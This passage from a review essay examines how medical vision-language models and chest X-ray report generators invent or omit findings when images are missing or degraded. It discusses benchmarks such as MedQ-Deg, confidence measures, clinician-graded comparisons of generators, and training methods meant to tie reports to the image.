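Here H is the entropy in bits, which is higher when the answers are more spread out. With the neutral prompt, Claude declined every time, so H is 0. For the young Black man, it declined in 57% of runs and named sarcoidosis in 43%, so H is 0.99. Averaging the two distributions gives 78.5% refusals and 21.5% sarcoidosis, with an H of 0.75. The divergence is therefore 0.75 − 0.99/2, or about 0.26. GPT-5.4 reached a divergence of 0.59 for both young Black patients, but rewording the prompt for one of them changed its answers by at most 0.043.

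Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, and Vohra points out that the experiment can't separate a stereotype from knowledge of disease rates. But the disease is rare in every group. Disease rates might explain why the model chose sarcoidosis over another guess, but they hardly explain why it named the disease in 77% of runs.

These answers also differ from the earlier worked example, in which the idealised model would never report a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) without evidence. GPT-5.4 reported one in more than half of its answers about a young white man, perhaps because textbooks often describe the condition in young men. A real model's language prior can give more weight to the disease that best fits a description than to the findings that are common on X-rays.

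Claude diagnosed a 65-year-old white man's skin mole as melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. In 62 of those, it acknowledged the missing image in its reasoning but still entered melanoma in the form's diagnosis field. Software that copied only that field into a patient's record would lose the warning. None of GPT-5.4's 77 sarcoidosis diagnoses for the young Black man had such a warning.

Small wording changes can also remove the effect entirely. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude went from answering melanoma 94% of the time to declining every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer for another patient hardly changed. The lower rates in this study are therefore not good evidence that the problem is solved in newer models. The form included a direct question about whether an image was present, which may have prompted some refusals, and Vohra warns against comparing the rates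 with earlier benchmarks.

### From a missing image to a poor one

Models can give specific medical detail without any visual evidence. When Asadi and colleagues asked about the tissue on a slide they had not supplied, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with microscopic detail. A detailed report on a poor X-ray therefore doesn't show that the X-ray was readable.

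Specialised report generators make a similar error when they write false comparisons with earlier scans. Kang and colleagues found these comparisons even in reports on patients with no imaging history.

There is also some evidence that models can follow the prior when an image is present. Asadi and colleagues removed every MicroVQA question that any of three models had answered correctly without its images, which left 240 of 1,042 questions. With the images restored, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on these, about what random guessing among five options would give. The remaining questions may simply be the hardest, and they concern microscopy rather than radiology. On MedXpertQA-MM, scores after the same procedure were 39.1% to 52.3%, so the images clearly helped there.

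Tests with no image do not give a rate of invented findings for noisy scans. A model may decline to write a report when there is no image but write a full one from a noisy scan, because the scan supplies visual tokens and looks like an X-ray. In that case the missing-image test would underestimate the problem. The test could also overestimate the problem, because a noisy scan usually retains some real evidence. Even the same model can answer differently under the two conditions. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers with no image, but answered No to every question about a finding when it received pure noise.

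The evidence left in a degraded image can greatly change the probability of a reported finding. If we treat GPT-5.4's 54% for pneumothorax as the prior probability for a young white man who doesn't have one, a noisy scan with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers it to 37%, and a ratio of 0.1 lowers it to 11%. If noise creates a false edge that looks like a collapsed lung and the ratio is 2, the probability rises to 70%. The missing-image test supplies only the prior, which could itself change once the model receives any image.

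*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to find mirages on real scans. It treats the result only as a proxy, because the answer alone can't show whether the model relied on the image. If the patient is healthy, for example, the report GPT-5 writes without the X-ray would closely match a correct report it writes after examining the X-ray properly.

Good behaviour on blank images may also not carry over to realistic ones. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten base models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of blank or mismatched images. After extra training, the mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining ones occurred on real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question, and a degraded X-ray resembles those more than a blank image.

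## Whether confidence falls as image quality falls

People who read chest X-rays express more doubt when the image is poor. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of readers' written reasoning about chest X-rays, hedging phrases such as "may", "likely" or "cannot exclude" appeared in 44.2% of the explanations for good images and 84.1% of those for suboptimal ones. Sicker patients may explain some of that gap, because readers also tended to hedge more when an image showed more findings. But the rate ranged only from 51.4% for images with no findings to 73.2% for images with four, so this probably doesn't account for the whole 40-point difference.

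A report generator should also become less certain as the image gets worse. Most evidence on whether models do this comes from question answering, and it suggests that their confidence falls less than their accuracy, if at all.

### Accuracy on damaged images

The largest test is MedQ-Deg, a March 2026 benchmark with 24,894 multiple-choice items covering X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, pathology slides and skin images. Its team damaged good images in 18 ways, each at a milder and a stronger level, and put the questions to 40 models, some general-purpose and some medical. The models chose answers rather than writing reports.

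Three radiologists reviewed the damaged images with their questions, and the team discarded about 8.3% of the pairs, for reasons that included damage so severe that no diagnostic content remained and "stronger" damage that nobody could see. Every remaining question should therefore have been answerable from its image. This makes the accuracy figures easier to interpret, but it also leaves the benchmark with no images for which the correct response is that nothing can be read.

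Mean accuracy on the damaged images was 36.6%, 3.0 points lower than on the clean ones. GPT-5 had the highest average, 64.5%, down 3.5 points. These averages give equal weight to six groups of skills, so half of the score depends on three groups (basic science, diagnostic reasoning and treatment) that contain only 636 of the 20,588 damaged items, or about 3%. Three models scored 0% on treatment, which is worse than guessing, so they probably failed to produce a usable answer letter.

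If every question counts equally, accuracy is much higher and GPT-5 no longer leads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for several models, including Gemma-3, which had the largest total loss, and Janus-Pro, which had the smallest. The last row is the mean of all 40 models.

| Model | Clean | Milder damage | Stronger damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 78B | 74.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
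| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 71.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 61.0 | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| MedGemma, 4B | 58.5 | 58.1 | 53.8 |
| Janus-Pro, 7B | 45.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Mean of 40 models | 61.5 | 60.4 | 55.7 |

MedQ-Deg describes this pattern as a "cliff effect" that ends in "catastrophic collapse". The decline is real, but "collapse" seems much too strong a word for it. Average accuracy fell by 1.2 points at the milder level of degradation and 5.8 at the stronger one, and no model lost more than 8.6. Correct guesses hide part of the damage. If every question had four options, a model could get 25% without looking at the image, and the average accuracy above that floor would fall from 36.5 points to 30.7, a loss of about 16%.

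The claim of a cliff is also weak. Three levels of quality are too few to locate a threshold, and the step from milder to stronger damage may be larger than that from clean to milder.

### X-ray, CT and MRI

MedQ-Deg presents accuracy for each type of scan in radar charts. Its results by type of damage also help distinguish between scan types, because some damage affects only images from certain machines. The table averages results across all 40 models and both levels of damage.

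| Damage | Images affected | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, exposure, contrast | all types | 63.5 | 2.0 |
| Low resolution, blur, bubbles | all types (bubbles: pathology only) | 59.2 | 3.0 |
| Noise | all types, plus low-dose noise in CT | 57.1 | 3.2 |
| Rotating or shifting the picture | all types | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Machine and slide artifacts | CT, MRI, pathology | 54.2 | 5.4 |

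CT and MRI scans make up 91% of the items in the last row, where the loss is largest. One artifact in this row is the streaking that appears when software reconstructs a CT scan from too few X-ray angles. None of these artifacts applies to ordinary X-rays, so the X-rays in the benchmark have only the more general kinds of damage.

Those general kinds of degradation only loosely imitate real X-ray faults. Rotating an image by a few degrees keeps nearly all of its information, whereas a patient who turns in front of the detector changes the outline of the heart in the image. Darkening or brightening a good image doesn't add the noise that comes with real underexposure. Shifting the image can push some anatomy out of view, but the benchmark has no separate test of cropping.

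The team also checked 2,000 questions about images that were poor when taken, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the artificially damaged images. This supports using the benchmark to rank models, but it doesn't establish that real faults lower scores by the same number of points as artificial damage does, since every model could lose another 15 points and the order would stay the same.

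### Calibration shift

To measure confidence, the MedQ-Deg team had each model answer the same question ten times, with settings that let the answers vary. A model that gives the same letter each time counts as confident, and one whose answers are scattered counts as unsure. The calculation uses the entropy H of the ten answers, in bits:

confidence = 1 − H / log₂(number of options)

Suppose there are four options, and nine of the ten answers agree. H is then 0.47 bits out of a possible 2, so the confidence is 0.77. Other splits give these values:

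| How ten answers split among four options | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.77 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.08 |

The calibration shift is a model's mean confidence minus its accuracy, and a positive value means overconfidence. If the mean confidence is 0.77 and the accuracy is 0.40, the shift is 0.37.

This confidence is not a probability of being right. A model that gave nine matching answers out of ten and was right 90% of the time would have a shift of −0.13, although most people would call it well calibrated. With four options, a model whose answers were split in proportion to their true chances of being right would have a shift of about zero or below. Because the formula is biased towards negative shifts, a clearly positive shift is good evidence of overconfidence.

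The shift was positive for all 40 models at every level of quality, and it grew as the damage got worse. But accuracy is part of the formula, so this growth means only that confidence did not fall as far as accuracy did, not that confidence rose. If the models' answers had agreed with each other as often on damaged images as on clean ones, the average shift would still have grown by about 0.012 at the milder level of damage and 0.058 at the stronger, from the loss of accuracy alone.

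MedQ-Deg calls this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the psychological finding that people with little skill at a task tend to overrate themselves. It also reports that weaker models had larger shifts on severely degraded images. This is partly because the shift is confidence minus accuracy, so a less accurate model has a larger shift at the same confidence. For example, two models with a confidence of 0.75 and accuracies of 0.65 and 0.45 have shifts of 0.10 and 0.30.

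A hospital might plan to run a model several times on each case and send the case to a radiologist whenever the answers disagree. If the answers still agree when the image is too poor to support them, this check will miss some of the cases that most need a radiologist's review.

### Agreement between answers and certainty in words

Agreement between repeated answers differs from the certainty expressed in a report's wording. A doctor usually sees one report and can judge the generator's confidence only from that wording. Ten reports on the same image could all mention a "possible small effusion", agreeing perfectly on a cautious statement. Or five could describe a definite effusion and five a clear chest, all without hedging.

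In Vohra's experiment without images, Claude Opus 4.7's answers strongly agreed on a diagnosis of melanoma. The agreement measure would count the model as confident, even though most of those answers expressed doubt by acknowledging that the image was missing.

A third measure is the probability that a model assigns to a word before writing it, which Lotfinia and colleagues used in their occlusion study for answers beginning with Yes or No. None of these measures can be substituted for another without checking that they agree. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) scores confidence from repeated sampling separately from the model's stated confidence, and the two often give different results for the same model.

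The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports findings that language models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it. Their stated confidence may also imitate the way people write in the training text without reflecting any uncertainty in the model. A report generator that did this would write "likely" where radiologists usually do, whether or not the image was clear.

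### Models rarely flag an unreadable image

MedQ-Deg left out unreadable images, but Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) deliberately included them in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*. They selected 100 normal and 100 diseased images each from brain MRI, chest X-rays and retinal OCT, which shows the layers at the back of the eye. The task was again question answering, with models asked whether disease was present. The study tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. Developers have since replaced several of these models.

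The team added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation to each image at two strengths. They measured accuracy on images with weak artefacts, which were still readable. Strong artefacts were meant to make a diagnosis impossible, so for those images they counted how often a model pointed out the poor quality.

| Scan | Accuracy on original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strongly degraded images flagged as poor |
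|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.34% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.06% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.46% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative to the original accuracy. For chest X-rays, a relative fall of 10.46% is a loss of about 6 percentage points, to roughly 54%, where random guessing would get 50%. Individual results could be much worse. For example, weak noise cut BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%.

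Weak artefacts generally made the models miss more disease on MRI and OCT. On chest X-rays, they made the models detect more disease, but accuracy fell because the models also called more healthy chests diseased. Cheng and colleagues suggest that anything that whitens the lungs can look like disease. The normal and pneumonia X-rays came from children aged one to five at a single hospital, while the COVID-19 X-rays came from other collections, so a model could have used differences between the sources instead of signs of disease.

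The low flagging rates are probably the more important result. On average, only about one in nine responses to severely degraded chest X-rays mentioned image quality. The rest gave a diagnosis or declined to answer on other grounds, such as the need to consult a specialist.

Including rotated scans makes these averages look somewhat worse than they should. A rotated scan keeps nearly all of its detail, so failing to flag one arguably shouldn't count as an error. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged none of the MRI images with strong rotation, but it flagged 94.5% of those with strong noise, which is closer to what a radiologist would call unreadable.

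The type of scan also matters. MedGemma flagged 78% of a set of real retinal photographs that eye specialists had judged ungradable. *MedQ-Bench* (2025) had 14 models judge the quality of medical images directly and describes their skills as "preliminary but unstable", which also seems to fit the results from Cheng and colleagues.

### The prompt can suppress a warning

Whether a model mentions poor image quality depends heavily on the answer format. In one comparison using strongly degraded MRI images, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged poor quality in 62.9% of the images when it could answer freely, but in only 5.1% when the prompt limited it to a category such as "diseased" or "normal". The model could evidently detect the problem, but the restricted format left little room to mention it.

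MedQ-Deg's prompt is even stricter, since it allows only a single letter with no explanation. A model that would have written "too blurred to judge" has to choose an option, and an answer without a recognisable letter counts as wrong. This rule may partly explain the overconfidence measured in MedQ-Deg. A free-text report is less restrictive, so a report generator could in principle be more cautious than the multiple-choice results suggest.

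Cheng and colleagues also penalised caution by counting refusals and remarks on poor quality as wrong answers for original and weakly degraded images. GPT-4o's sensitivity on chest X-rays with weak motion was 80.9% when it had to give only a category, but fell to 33.1% when it had to reason step by step, largely because it refused more often. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these refusals may have been responsible.

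Longer answers also give a model more chances to contradict itself. When MedGemma reasoned step by step about chest X-rays, its final answer conflicted with its reasoning in 20.4% of cases on the original images and 42.7% on images with weak motion added. The equivalent in a full report would be a findings section that describes an effusion, followed by an impression of a normal chest. Both statements can be free of hedges, so counting hedges would miss the contradiction.

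### Hedging in generated reports

Studies that measure how often generated reports hedge at different levels of image quality are hard to find. Some researchers have trained report generators to express uncertainty, but a model could do well on their tests without hedging more when the image is poor.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes one such method, which uses reinforcement learning to train the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma to add a confidence score, either for the whole report or for each sentence. The model writes the findings section from a patient's chest X-rays and the stated reason for the examination. The method trains only the scores, so it is not meant to change the medical content.

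The training rewarded confidence that matched the report's GREEN score, so it inherits GREEN's weaknesses. A generator that had learned this target perfectly would state 80% confidence in the earlier example report that denied the patient's pneumothorax. The score for single sentences measures whether the reference report supports each sentence. It can therefore lower the confidence of an invented finding, but it misses findings that the generator omits, because they have no sentence to score.

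*UR²-MLLM* (2026) trains a generator on the doubts that radiologists wrote down. The model learns to mark the regions of the X-ray where the radiologist was unsure, analyze those regions again, and use more cautious wording. These doubts make sense as training data because radiologists hedge for a reason. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) treats their hedging as deliberate and assigns probabilities to the phrases they use.

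A radiologist's wording is only a partial guide to image quality, since minimal reports often don't mention it. Hedging also depends on the disease. In *CheXthought*, readers expressed uncertainty most often about pneumonia (78.1%) and least often about pneumothorax (47.7%). A generator could learn to write "possible pneumonia" on every image, whatever its quality, and still hedge about as often overall as a radiologist.

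A change in wording would also have to match a change in accuracy. Even for the human readers in *CheXthought*, 23.0% of explanations were confident but disagreed with the original report, and 22.7% were uncertain but agreed with it. Ratings of a report's clarity can't show whether wording matches accuracy, since an invented finding can be stated clearly. A better measure would check whether the hedges a generator adds on a degraded image apply to the statements that have become wrong.

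## What radiologists found when they checked generated reports

No published study appears to have had clinicians grade full reports that a model wrote from deliberately degraded images or from images independently rated as poor. Zhu and colleagues sorted images by quality but scored the reports automatically. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, radiologists read X-rays with blacked-out regions but did not review reports on them. In the studies where clinicians checked generated reports, the images came from ordinary hospital practice and nobody sorted the results by image quality.

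### Six reports on each emergency patient

The most detailed comparison of several generators is *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It used frontal chest X-rays of 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. Every patient also had a chest CT on the same day.

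Five generators each wrote a full report from every X-ray: AIRead (from the Korean company Soombit.ai), Lingshu (Alibaba), MAIRA-2 (Microsoft), MedGemma (Google DeepMind) and MedVersa (Harvard). They received no clinical history or earlier scans. Each patient had six reports, including the hospital's own.

Three thoracic radiologists, with one, two and four years of experience after their fellowships, graded all six reports while looking at the X-ray. They saw the reports in random order, without being told who or what wrote them. The blinding was probably incomplete, because the hospital's reports had a median of five words and MedGemma's had 275. (MedGemma's prompt was only "Describe this X-ray", according to the supplement from Lim and colleagues, which may explain the length.) The radiologists also had no washout period, or time to forget a case between reports. If one report mentioned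 an effusion, they could have looked for it when they graded the next.

The radiologists graded the reports mainly on RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale. A grade of 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss and 3 an unacceptable miss. The letter "b" marks a disagreement likely to matter clinically, so 3b is the worst grade. The radiologists also judged whether a doctor could use the report with minor edits at most, whether it contained a hallucination, and how clear its language was. Each report received three ratings, and the table gives percentages of individual ratings.

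| Source | RADPEER 3b | Acceptable | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9 | 74.3 | 0.1 | 78.1 |
| AIRead | 5.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 | 82.9 |
| MedGemma | 16.8 | 71.4 | 5.4 | 69.7 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5 | 65.6 | 17.4 | 78.4 |
| MedVersa | 25.9 | 63.7 | 12.3 | 88.4 |
| Lingshu | 43.0 | 41.1 | 11.0 | 88.0 |

AIRead received fewer of the worst grades than the radiologists did, and the other four received more. The three readers often disagreed about which reports deserved a 3b. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For AIRead's reports alone it was 0.07, although κ tends to be low when a grade is rare.

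The human reports are also an unusual standard. Residents wrote most of them, and board-certified radiologists wrote the rest during a national strike that added emergency shifts to their normal work. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the strike may have made the radiologists look worse. They also note that some radiologists may have seen the CT before finalising their report, which could have made them look better.

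### Hallucinations and invented findings

Lim and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination if nobody could have derived it from a single frontal X-ray. Examples are comparisons with an earlier scan, references to a side view, patient history and measured distances. An invented pneumothorax does not count, because a frontal X-ray can show a pneumothorax.

Lim and colleagues marked both a false positive and a hallucination in the reports for one of their sample cases, a 35-year-old man with fluid around the heart and the left lung. The false positive was a pneumothorax that MedVersa reported but the man did not have. The hallucination was Lingshu's comparison of the image with an earlier scan it had never received. In another case, Lingshu reported a breathing tube in a woman who had none, which they also marked as a false positive.

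The hallucination column therefore mostly measures errors that a generator could make on a perfect image. MAIRA-2's rate may be high because its developers built it to use earlier scans and side views, and Lim and colleagues left those inputs blank.

The CT scans provide a better measure of invented and omitted findings. Radiologists reviewed each CT for 15 abnormalities, and a program checked the reports for the same 15. The next table gives error rates for the two most common findings, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities. "Invented" is the percentage of patients without the finding on CT whose report stated it, and "omitted" is the percentage of patients with the finding on CT whose report did not.

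| Source | Effusion invented | Effusion omitted | Lung opacity invented | Lung opacity omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2.5 | 56.9 | 14.9 | 39.3 |
| AIRead | 8.0 | 31.7 | 29.4 | 22.2 |
| MedGemma | 25.0 | 28.2 | 52.5 | 23.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 8.7 | 56.4 | 17.2 | 48.6 |
| MedVersa | 2.9 | 52.0 | 13.1 | 60.7 |
| Lingshu | 9.8 | 78.7 | 10.9 | 83.7 |

MedGemma had the lowest hallucination rate of the four open models but invented effusions and lung opacities far more often than any other source. AIRead's hallucination rate was 0.3%, yet it reported a lung opacity in 29.4% of the patients whose CT showed none, about twice the radiologists' rate, and an enlarged heart in 22.1% of the patients without one, compared with 1.7% for the radiologists. Its low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that it rarely invents findings.

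The CT-based rates also have problems. Some omitted findings were invisible on the X-ray. For example, one woman's X-ray looked normal to every reader, although her CT showed faint opacities in both lungs. Some invented findings may have been reasonable readings of a misleading image.

The program that extracted the findings could also have inflated MedGemma's figures, because MedGemma tends to list possibilities and the program may have counted some of them as findings. In one patient, a pneumothorax had compressed a lung, and MedGemma described the lung as a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation.

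### Clear reports were not more accurate

The readers rated the language clear in 88.4% of ratings for MedVersa's reports and 78.1% for the radiologists' reports. But MedVersa's reports received the worst RADPEER grade nearly twice as often as the radiologists' did. Lingshu's reports were about as clear as MedVersa's, but they omitted 84% of the lung opacities and all nine cases of pneumothorax. One of those cases was a 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax that every other generator described.

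AIRead did well on both clarity and accuracy, so clear language did not always go with inaccuracy. The six sources show that a doctor can't rely on clear writing as a sign that a report is accurate, but they are too few to establish whether clearer reports tend to be more or less accurate.

Lim and colleagues did not test whether a single generator's clearer reports were also its more accurate ones. A hospital that has already installed a generator would need to know this.

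The clarity ratings are weak evidence because the three readers' agreement was slightly worse than chance (κ = −0.10). All three agreed on whether the language was clear for only 49.2% of reports, and for only 15.3% of MedGemma's. Lim and colleagues report that one reader consistently gave MedGemma's long lists low scores. If two readers had called all of MedGemma's reports clear and the third had called none clear, its score would have been 66.7%, close to the actual 69.7%. The 10-point gap between MedVersa and the radiologists could therefore change with different readers, especially readers outside Korea, who usually see longer reports.

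### Image quality and ties to AIRead's maker

The sample probably included many poor images. Lim and colleagues excluded no patients because of image quality, and 241 of the 478 X-rays were AP views. But neither the article nor its supplement reports results by projection, image quality or whether the X-ray was portable. The only subgroups are by the patient's sex, the patient's age and the experience of the radiologist who wrote the original report.

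The table gives the percentage of ratings that were RADPEER 3b in each age group. Age is a very rough substitute for image quality. Older patients probably have more bedside images, but they also have more disease.

| Source | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| AIRead | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| MedGemma | 13.9 | 19.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.0 | 30.7 |
| MedVersa | 20.9 | 29.9 |
| Lingshu | 37.4 | 47.5 |

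Reports from every source were worse for older patients. The rate nearly doubled for both the radiologists and MAIRA-2, so older patients seem to be harder for people as well as models. Lim and colleagues could split their existing ratings by projection without new readings. That comparison still wouldn't separate the effects of image quality and illness, but it would test image quality more directly than a comparison by age does.

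In the 2025 preprint, Lim and colleagues list Soombit.ai, the company behind the study's best-performing model, as an affiliation of both co-senior authors, Saehoon Kim and Hyungjin Kim. The three readers list only the hospital and its medical school as affiliations, but they are also co-authors, and one ran the statistical analysis. None of this shows that the grading was biased, but it makes a repeat by an independent group more important, particularly because the blinding was imperfect.

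The comparison may also have favored AIRead because its training data included reports from 11 Korean hospitals and its median report was 10 words long, close to the local style. MedGemma and MedVersa were trained to write reports mainly on the Boston reports in MIMIC-CXR. AIRead's lead might therefore be smaller at an American hospital.

### Flamingo-CXR and intensive-care patients

Tanno and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) had experts compare reports from a generator called Flamingo-CXR with clinicians' reports. According to the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, at least half of the raters judged the generated report equal to or better than the clinician's in 77.7% of 300 cases from one dataset and 56.1% of 303 cases from another. The higher figure is for inpatients and outpatients and the lower one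 is for intensive care, according to *ChestX-Transcribe*, a paper on another generator.

The gap is 21.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 29 if each case is independent. Poorer images or sicker patients might explain it. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which introduced MedGemma, experts rated 68% of MedGemma's reports on normal examinations as equal to or better than the originals, but only 49% of its reports on abnormal ones. That 19-point gap is nearly as large, even though the comparison did not sort images by quality.

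Preferences are also a poor measure of the number of errors. A generated report can contain a serious error and still be preferred if the clinician's report contains a worse one, and the systematic review notes clinically significant errors in both kinds of report. The "at least half" rule also benefits the model, because a case would count in its favour if two experts rated it and disagreed.

Tanno and colleagues also tested Flamingo-CXR as a drafting tool. Radiologists corrected its drafts where necessary by replacing sentences or adding content, according to the review *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*. Replaced sentences may have contained invented findings, and added ones may supply omitted findings, so these edits could help separate the two kinds of error, although radiologists can't add findings that aren't visible in the image.

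Other studies of drafting tools grade the report after a radiologist has edited it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,980 X-ray readings in live care. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient with AI drafts, and the reports' accuracy did not change. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. These results are encouraging for supervised use, but they don't measure how many errors the drafts contained.

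### Separate counts on ordinary images

Some clinician reviews count invented findings separately from omitted ones. In a large chest X-ray study covered by the same systematic review, readers found false positives in 11.3% of ratings for generated reports and 9.7% for radiologists' reports. The rates for false negatives were 18.5% and 17.8%. The model was only slightly worse than the radiologists on both counts on these images, but the ratings are not independent because several could concern the same case.

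Results can be much worse on unfamiliar images. In the local cohort that Fan and colleagues tested, the two physicians found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in each of the baseline model's 22 reports and in 20 of the improved model's 22. Their assessment was not a formal blinded study, and these counts do not distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones.

There is less evidence on CT. For *ClinFusion* (2026), which introduces a multimodal medical model, six radiologists reviewed reports on 100 chest X-rays, 100 chest CTs and 100 abdominal CTs. They ranked four systems on hallucinated findings and, separately, on missed abnormalities. These rankings don't measure how often each system hallucinated, so even the best one could have invented a finding in every report.

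Some reviews count incorrect statements and important omissions in the same category. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), a paper on a generator that uses earlier scans, radiologists judged 60.7% of 135 generated reports completely correct and another 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions. A further category covers reports that contain incorrect statements, lack important findings, or both.

### A study that would answer the question

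The best starting point would be retakes such as Zhu and colleagues' 100 pairs, which show each patient at two levels of quality. The repeat examinations in *Call to Action* are less suitable because they took place up to a week later, by which time an effusion could have grown or been drained. Researchers could also degrade good images artificially, which gives as many pairs as they like but only imitates real faults. Using both would show whether artificial damage produces the same errors as real damage.

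Radiologists should then grade the images and name the fault in each. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* took this approach when testing a tool that detects findings but does not write reports. Two radiologists rated each X-ray's quality on a five-point scale and noted the reason for any fault. They also used side views, other examinations and CT scans to establish what each patient had.

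The generator would write one report from each image, using the same prompt and settings. Readers would check both reports against the better image, and against a CT if available, without knowing which image the generator had received. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the graders saw only the image given to the generators.

To keep readers blind to each report's source, researchers could convert every report into a list of statements in the same format, keeping the hedges and remarks on image quality because these are part of what the study measures. Each reader should see only one of the two reports on a patient, or see them several weeks apart. Experienced readers would probably be best. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, both residents and senior radiologists rated original reports above generated ones, but the difference was larger among the senior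 radiologists, perhaps because they noticed more errors.

The marking scheme needs separate counts of invented findings, omitted findings and statements of limitation. Two existing studies come close:

- For *RadRef*, two radiologists independently marked false findings and omissions in 200 reports on 100 X-rays. Half of the reports came from MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad, and the other half were the radiologists' own.
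- For *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists checked reports on 97 examinations against the images, marking relevance and accuracy in each of 12 categories. They judged the original report by the same rules and did not assume that it was correct.

After marking a report, the readers would look at the poorer image and decide whether each finding was still visible there. Suppose the good image shows a small effusion at the base of the right lung, and the poor image cuts off that part of the chest. The report from the poor image could then fall into any of these categories:

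| Report from the poor image | How to count it |
|---|---|
| "Small right pleural effusion" | correct, but a lucky guess |
| "No pleural effusion" | omitted finding, denied |
| no mention of the pleura | omitted finding, not mentioned |
| "Right lung base not included" | justified statement of limitation |

The readers would also need to count unjustified limitations. Otherwise, a generator could do well by calling every image unreadable.

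The study would probably need more than 100 pairs. Let b be the share of patients with an invented finding only in the report from the poor image, and c the share with one only in the report from the good image. The effect of poor quality is b − c, and for n patients its standard error is:

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If b is 18% and c is 8%, the effect is 10 percentage points. With 100 patients, the standard error is 5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 20. With 400 patients, it runs from about 5 to 15. Measuring the effect on rare findings would require an even larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more patients who have them. If 5% of patients have a pneumothorax, 100 pairs would include only about five patients with one.

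Radiologists who have not seen the good images should also write reports from the poor ones, and the readers should mark those reports the same way as the generated ones. Some omissions are unavoidable because the image doesn't show the finding. The human reports would show how many errors a careful radiologist makes on the same images, and how often they call part of the chest unreadable.

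## Methods meant to keep a report tied to a poor image

Developers can try to tie a report more closely to the image by changing how the model is trained, changing how it chooses each word, supplying reports on similar cases, or checking the input and the output. Of the methods below, only dual-loop training has published results for full reports on X-rays graded as poor. For the others, the effect of a poor image has to be inferred from how the method works.

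### Training across quality levels

Zhu and colleagues developed dual-loop training alongside their quality benchmark. The method favours model changes that help at several levels of image quality.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss L, which is high when the model gives the radiologist's words a low probability. The gradient g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. At each iteration, the method randomly divides the three quality levels into a support set S and a query set Q. For example, S might contain the standard and severe images, and Q the mild ones.

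The inner loop takes a trial step based only on the support images, where α is the size of the step:

θ′ = θ − α g_S

The outer loop then trains the model to have a low loss on the query images after that step:

minimise L_Q(θ − α g_S)

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

L_Q(θ − α g_S) ≈ L_Q(θ) − α (g_Q · g_S)

The gradient-agreement term, g_Q · g_S, equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the two sets of images would change the model in similar ways, and negative when those changes would conflict. Because the term has a minus sign, making the gradients agree can reduce the total.

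Suppose a model has two parameters, α is 0.01 and the support gradient is (3, 1). If the query gradient is (2, 1), the dot product is 7, and the trial step lowers the query loss by about 0.07. If the query gradient is (−2, 1), the dot product is −5, and the same step raises the query loss by about 0.05.

Zhu and colleagues argue that signs of disease produce similar gradients at every quality level, while noise produces unrelated or conflicting ones. The method should therefore keep the signs of disease and filter out the noise. They don't measure whether it does, and it could also keep the language prior. "No pneumothorax" is common at every quality level, so the gradients that make it more probable will also be similar.

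The table compares R2GenGPT with and without dual-loop training.

| Images | Training | Precision | Recall | Label F1 | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | baseline | 0.337 | 0.254 | 0.275 | 0.279 |
| Standard | dual-loop | 0.334 | 0.259 | 0.277 | 0.280 |
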